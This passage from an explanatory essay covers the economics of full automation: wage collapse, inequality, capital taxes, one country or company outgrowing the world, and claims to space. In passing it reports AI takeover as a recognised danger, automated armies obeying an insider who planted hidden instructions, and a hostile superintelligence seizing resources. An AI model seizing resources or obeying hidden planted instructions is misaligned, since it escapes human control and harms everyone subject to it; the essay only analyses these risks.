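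Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how much the human touch is worth. He and his colleagues found that people asked to pay real money for an art print offered much more for a unique one by a human artist than for a unique one by AI. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human print dropped sharply, while offers for the AI print did not change. Imas told Patel that buyers seemed to value a connection with the artist. A doctor's work might similarly keep its value if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. He admits economists lack the data to say how many jobs are like this.

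Trammell replied that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people with enough yogurt, tents and horses would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. He expects automated industries to keep inventing new products, though he thinks it could go either way.

This argument about spending matters more for GDP than for factories. GDP values goods at their prices, so a millionfold increase in robots could add little to it if robots became almost worthless. With σ at 0.3 and human services starting at 5 per cent of GDP, even infinite output of everything else would multiply GDP by only 3.6. But Shulman is most interested in energy, mining, computers, manufacturing and weapons, and buyers of goods like solar panels don't need a personal connection with the maker. Jones could be right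 about GDP and physical industry could still explode, as long as machines could run the whole chain of production without people.

Trammell suggested a way to check whether machines are getting closer to making machines without human labour. For any product, economists can add up the labour used at every stage, including the labour that built the machines. Counted this way, capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50 per cent. It would approach 100 per cent if machines could make machines unaided.

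### Wages and ownership

Workers today receive about 60 per cent of all income. If a machine can do the same job for a few cents an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more, so wages for that work could collapse. Wages could still rise in jobs where customers insist on a human. Otherwise income would go to the owners of machines, land and other resources.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, so each extra machine lowered returns on capital and raised wages. They think full automation would remove this check on inequality.

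Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. Poorer households with some wealth hold it mostly in their homes, and an ordinary house would contribute nothing to a robot economy. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they think the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving at a higher rate and earning higher returns than everyone else, the gap would keep widening.

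Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. They have grown quickly by combining foreign machines and methods with their own cheap labour, which would no longer be an advantage.

### Sharing by policy

Shulman is less worried about poverty. Some governments already spend half of their country's GDP, and even a small share of a vastly larger economy would make everyone rich. One per cent of an economy a hundred times larger would equal all of today's output. He thinks voters would demand even more redistribution than now, because a person who could earn $500,000 a year by working could receive $100 million from a share of land and resources.

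He also expects redistribution to do less economic harm. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing. In an economy that has grown until only natural resources limit it, governments could instead auction the right to use those resources, which would not reduce the supply of land or sunlight.

Trammell and Patel agree that resource taxes do little damage but doubt that they would contain inequality. Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, so a tax on them could now raise no more than that. The resource share should approach 100 per cent once industry has filled the planet, which is the situation Shulman describes, but it might stay low for a long time before then. The two positions are compatible. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5 per cent of it, divided equally, would give everyone five times today's average income, but the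 other 95 per cent would go to the owners of capital.

For this reason, Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, along with heavy taxes on large inheritances. They accept that such taxes would slow growth more than they do today, because growth would depend directly on reinvestment. Owners could also avoid the capital tax more easily by investing abroad. At a return of 5 per cent a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one, but at 100 per cent it takes a year. The tax would therefore require countries to cooperate just when each had the most to gain from attracting robot factories.

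In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, one of several replies, Albrecht (2026) criticised the essay for mixing together separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really bears a tax. Keeping these questions separate matters because, even if labour's share fell to zero, a capital tax might not be the only remedy. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel describe a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, that would not discourage saving in a simple model of such an economy. But they object that it would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated, and they want ordinary people to keep some power as well as an income.

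Imas similarly worries that under a universal basic income, people who cannot earn a living would depend on whoever was in office to keep sending the money. Giving everyone shares in companies would provide firmer rights, but somebody would have to choose the companies, and today's leading companies might fail. Trammell suggested to Patel that governments could pay for the shares with a broad tax instead of seizing them from a few famous firms.

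The transition could be harder than the outcome, because AI might displace many workers before it creates enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely, since technology able to replace so many people should also make the economy grow quickly. Imas pointed to American telephone operators, who lost their jobs gradually between 1920 and 1940 and mostly found worse-paid ones. A decline that slow might hurt people without ever seeming urgent enough to prompt a response. In June 2026 he saw little evidence that AI had reduced employment, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior programmers.

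All of these policies need a government that wants to share. Shulman's optimism applies mainly to democracies. Norway and Alaska spread their oil money widely, but in other places a small elite steals most of the oil money. Dictators still depend on their people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, which limits how badly they can treat them. Robots could replace people in all of these roles. Shulman thinks that foreign pressure and the freedom to emigrate would then be among the few protections left. He thinks even a callous ruler might let people leave, because the ruler would lose so little by it.

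## Who would control the resources, on Earth and in space

How a government shares its country's wealth matters less if another country ends up controlling nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat that possibility as one of several "grand challenges", developments that make the future significantly better or worse depending on how people handle them. Their list also includes new weapons, the rights of digital minds and a takeover by AI itself, which they take seriously as a separate danger but leave mostly to other writers. According to a footnote, the way people handle a grand challenge must change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together. Nobody can measure that gap, so the number mainly shows that the bar is low. A dictatorship that permanently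 seized one per cent of all resources would count, even if it threatened nobody's survival.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

If two countries follow the same path of ordinary exponential growth and one is a year ahead, the ratio between their outputs never changes. At 3 per cent growth, the leader is always 3 per cent larger. In an industrial explosion the growth rate itself would rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the effect with an economy whose output at time t is e^(t²). A leader that is one unit of time ahead is larger by a factor of

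e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

That is 2.7 times at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The follower stays one unit of time behind, but far more growth happens in each successive unit.

This toy example leaves out the limits to growth. If both countries eventually reached the same limits on energy and materials, the follower would get there one unit later and the gap would close. A lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to take something the follower cannot get afterwards.

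MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to gain control of resources without a war. A leading country or company could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations before others realised their value. It could build solar farms across the high seas, where the law is unclear and an established installation would be hard to remove. It could also file enormous numbers of patents, or use its temporary influence to write international rules in its favour.

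Some countries would also grow faster than others, because a state that makes its people save more, or ignores environmental damage, can put more of its output into new factories. In the earlier example of factories that copy themselves in two years, three-quarters of them made more factories, so their number grew 1.75-fold each round. In a country that used only half of its factories to make more, the number would grow 1.5-fold. If both countries started with the same number, the high-saving one would have almost five times as many after ten rounds. Ten rounds would take twenty years at the original pace, but only twenty months if the copying time fell to two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that such differences could shift power decisively away from democracies, although democracies have also invested heavily when they felt threatened, as in the Second World War.

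### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could dominate through growth alone. In his model, larger economies grow faster. If a country began with 60 per cent of world output and stopped trading with everyone else, its output would become infinite by the time the rest of the world's had tripled. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but the leader would be far ahead by then.

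Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow like a single economy. A leader that cut itself off would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and the United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. That figure applies the eightfold rise to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

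No country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept that, because an economy that doubled at least once a year would soon recover the loss.

He takes copying more seriously. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century because it is easier to adopt a technology than to invent it, and a rival that obtains one advanced robot can take it apart to learn how it works. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would make a lot of money by directing German workers in German factories, so the first self-replicating robots might mostly be abroad. To prevent this, the American government would have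 to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort, most plausibly by an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on AI chips.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AIs in a data centre do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets and foreign governments will have nobody to recruit. Even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good argument that spying would be less effective, but companies could still spread the technology by selling it.

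### Armies that do not need supporters

Voters and businesses would resist a plan that made their country poorer for the sake of future dominance, so Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might be more likely to carry one out. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how automation would make such a seizure easier. An automated army has no soldiers to refuse orders and obeys whoever controls its software. That could be a president, an insider who planted hidden instructions or a foreign hacker. A regime could also keep its workforce loyal indefinitely by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and replacing the whole workforce from that copy whenever it liked.

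A company might try to outgrow the world by itself. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then more than half of the world's productive capital, which Forethought puts at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, the company would reach $512 trillion after nine doublings. If rivals needed nine months to catch up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but he later decided that faster doubling was more plausible because a software intelligence explosion might come first. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it built an industrial base that could produce an army.

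### The Solar System

Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "two-billionths", which is about four times too much), and some materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant on asteroids, moons and other planets. Industry in space could therefore become much larger than industry on Earth, and whoever built it first could dominate everyone else without attacking them or making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, a modest regional power in the mid-1500s that expanded its territory 50-fold by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than the peoples it conquered. Modern Russia is still powerful largely because it inherited that land. The comparison shows that territory can outlast the advantage that won it, but also that territory alone is not enough to dominate the world, since Russia never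 did.

An industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so a country that arrived a year late might find the leader's machines already at work on the best asteroids. The leader might not, however, claim a larger share of space than it already had of world output. Forethought points out that if a country with 60 per cent of world output claimed 60 per cent of the resources in space, its relative position would not improve. But that position could become permanent. A country that briefly produced 90 per cent of world output could claim 90 per cent of the Solar System, and the others would remain behind even after matching its technology.

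In a later paper, summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page, the organisation's researchers Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse distinguish between occupying scarce assets, such as the best lunar sites, and using force, such as interceptors in orbit that destroy rockets at launch. They think there is about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space would give the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it would make a decisive strategic advantage possible. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest that permanent dominance through space, which would be a disaster, is unlikely.

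The United States is the likely first mover. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Parrack and Davidson discuss why it could have around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's giant Starship rocket is flying. Much of that power would belong to SpaceX, which already carries out five of every six American launches, according to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock others out but not use it.

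The contest between economies on Earth might also decide who gets the Solar System. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that a country with a huge intelligence advantage on Earth could defeat a rival that had already started to surround the Sun with solar collectors.

### Other stars

Reaching other stars would take little energy compared with what the Sun produces. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Each probe would need about 5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, or roughly eight hours of the world's present energy use, so the whole fleet would need about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. An industry that captured a millionth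 of the Sun's output could supply this energy in under six months.

This is a minimum, because it assumes perfect efficiency and leaves out the energy needed to slow down on arrival. It also assumes that a kilogram of machinery could start a new industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak and eventually a forest. But a probe would have to start with bare rock, without the soil, water and air that an acorn needs.

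MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that a settled star system would be easy to defend, so whoever arrived first would keep it. Distance increases the resources an attack requires and reduces what the attacker can gain, and defenders could spread a cloud of dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. They admit that they know of no standard analysis and that popular portrayals usually favour the attacker.

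Shulman was more cautious when he spoke to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* in 2023. He agreed that dust and distance help the defender, but pointed out that a star releases its energy over billions of years. An attacker could spend a thousand years of a star's output on conquering another star, hold it for a billion years and gain far more energy than it spent. The attacker would gain little if the defenders could use up the star's energy quickly. Shulman said he did not know which side would have the advantage, so the claim that the first division of the stars would last for ever is a conjecture.

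Ownership would also affect how many minds existed and how well they lived. Patel asked whether population must grow until resources can barely support it. Shulman answered that AIs can copy themselves so quickly that a single owner who wanted unlimited copies could make enough to use up all of that owner's resources. With secure property rights, crowded territories could exist beside rich and spacious ones. An equal basic income for every mind would break down, because people would keep creating minds until the payment was barely enough to support each one. He suggested that the law could require anyone who creates a mind to give it a minimum of wealth.

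Some people would not want every star system to govern itself, even if each were safe from its neighbours. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor warn that one rogue system could create suffering on an enormous scale, or perhaps set off a physical catastrophe that spread at the speed of light, and that nobody could punish it in time. They propose that every probe carry a superintelligent enforcer, strong enough to control the new colony and required to put a copy of itself on any probe the colony sent out. It would enforce a few universal rules and otherwise leave people alone. Delaney and Taylor accept that this could lock in bad rules, expose every colony to the same software fault and require extensive surveillance. They would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the enforcer would keep to its narrow task.

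### Rules agreed in advance

The main existing law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nations to appropriate any part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, an essay that defends space as a commons, describes disputes over whether this ban covers companies as well as states, and whether it covers minerals already extracted. The essay favours the traditional reading, in which the ban covers both, because private property depends on a state to protect it. American policy has moved the other way. A law that Congress passed in 2015 lets citizens own the space resources they extract, so a ban on owning an asteroid would do little to constrain a company able to mine all of it. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2021) held that clearer property rights did not require major changes to international agreements.

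MacAskill and Moorhouse propose restrictions that could range from informal norms to UN approval for each claim or an outright ban on using space resources. The rules might be temporary, or take effect only when an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached one per cent of Earth's. That threshold may be close, since the space economy reached $613 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026), or about half of one per cent of world output. Most of this comes from satellites that serve customers on Earth, so the threshold would need a better definition.

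They suggest that countries should allow missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international consent. Governments might accept this easily, because few have plans that it would disrupt. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* similarly suggests that countries may agree most easily on questions that are not urgent. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt goes further in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), arguing that nobody should begin irreversible settlement until safeguards against suffering have proved robust.

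In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements on space by around 2027. They cited an informal UN paper on the UNISPACE IV conference, but said they relied mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants. Scott Pace, in *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023), thought a new agreement between states was unlikely because relations with China and Russia had deteriorated, though he noted that countries had concluded the 1967 treaty during the Cold War.

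A broader bargain between the United States and China would also cover power on Earth. Each would promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. This argument, like their hope that abundance will favour cooperation, fails for a government determined to outrank its rivals. The bargain also depends on neither side knowing who will win, so the likely winner will have less reason to sign the longer they wait. Parrack estimates that the United States already has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

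Someone would also have to make the winner keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI could eventually help, for instance by verifying that each side's automated forces must obey the treaty. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests that several countries could develop AGI together, or that democracies other than the United States could take a larger role in supplying chips. Either would give other countries some leverage before the outcome was clear, though he warns that such measures could also feed an arms race.

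### Leaving it to superintelligence

Perhaps none of this needs settling now, because a hostile superintelligent AI will take the resources whatever the law says, and people can ask one that does what they want to design better rules. One writer of the scenario *AI 2040 Plan A* says that by that stage people should, in practice, mostly hand such problems to AI, but concedes that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult.

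MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. They see little value in preparing for nanotechnology, for example, because it will probably arrive late. But a group could seize power with the help of AI that was not yet superintelligent, and that group would then control any later superintelligence. Treaties take years because people and governments have to negotiate them, and better advice might not speed them up much. Early rules can last a long time, as the Outer Space Treaty has.

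MacAskill and Moorhouse's most convincing reply concerns the bargain between the United States and China. Sharing is attractive to both while neither knows which will win, and no adviser can restore that uncertainty once one side has won. Their argument for setting rules early is weaker, because an overwhelmingly powerful country could ignore a treaty. They answer that a clear law would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. The present treaty gives those countries a much weaker basis for intervening because its meaning is disputed.

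Other critics doubt that today's ideas of ownership would survive. *On Owning Galaxies* mocks the belief that shares in AI companies will buy moons and galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination. A reply on LessWrong grants that property rights might disappear but argues that AI could instead follow its makers' instructions and redistribute nothing, in which case the claims people had made beforehand would matter a great deal. A temporary ban on interstellar probes makes sense on either view, because it would keep the first launch from settling the question of ownership before anyone had consulted a superintelligence.
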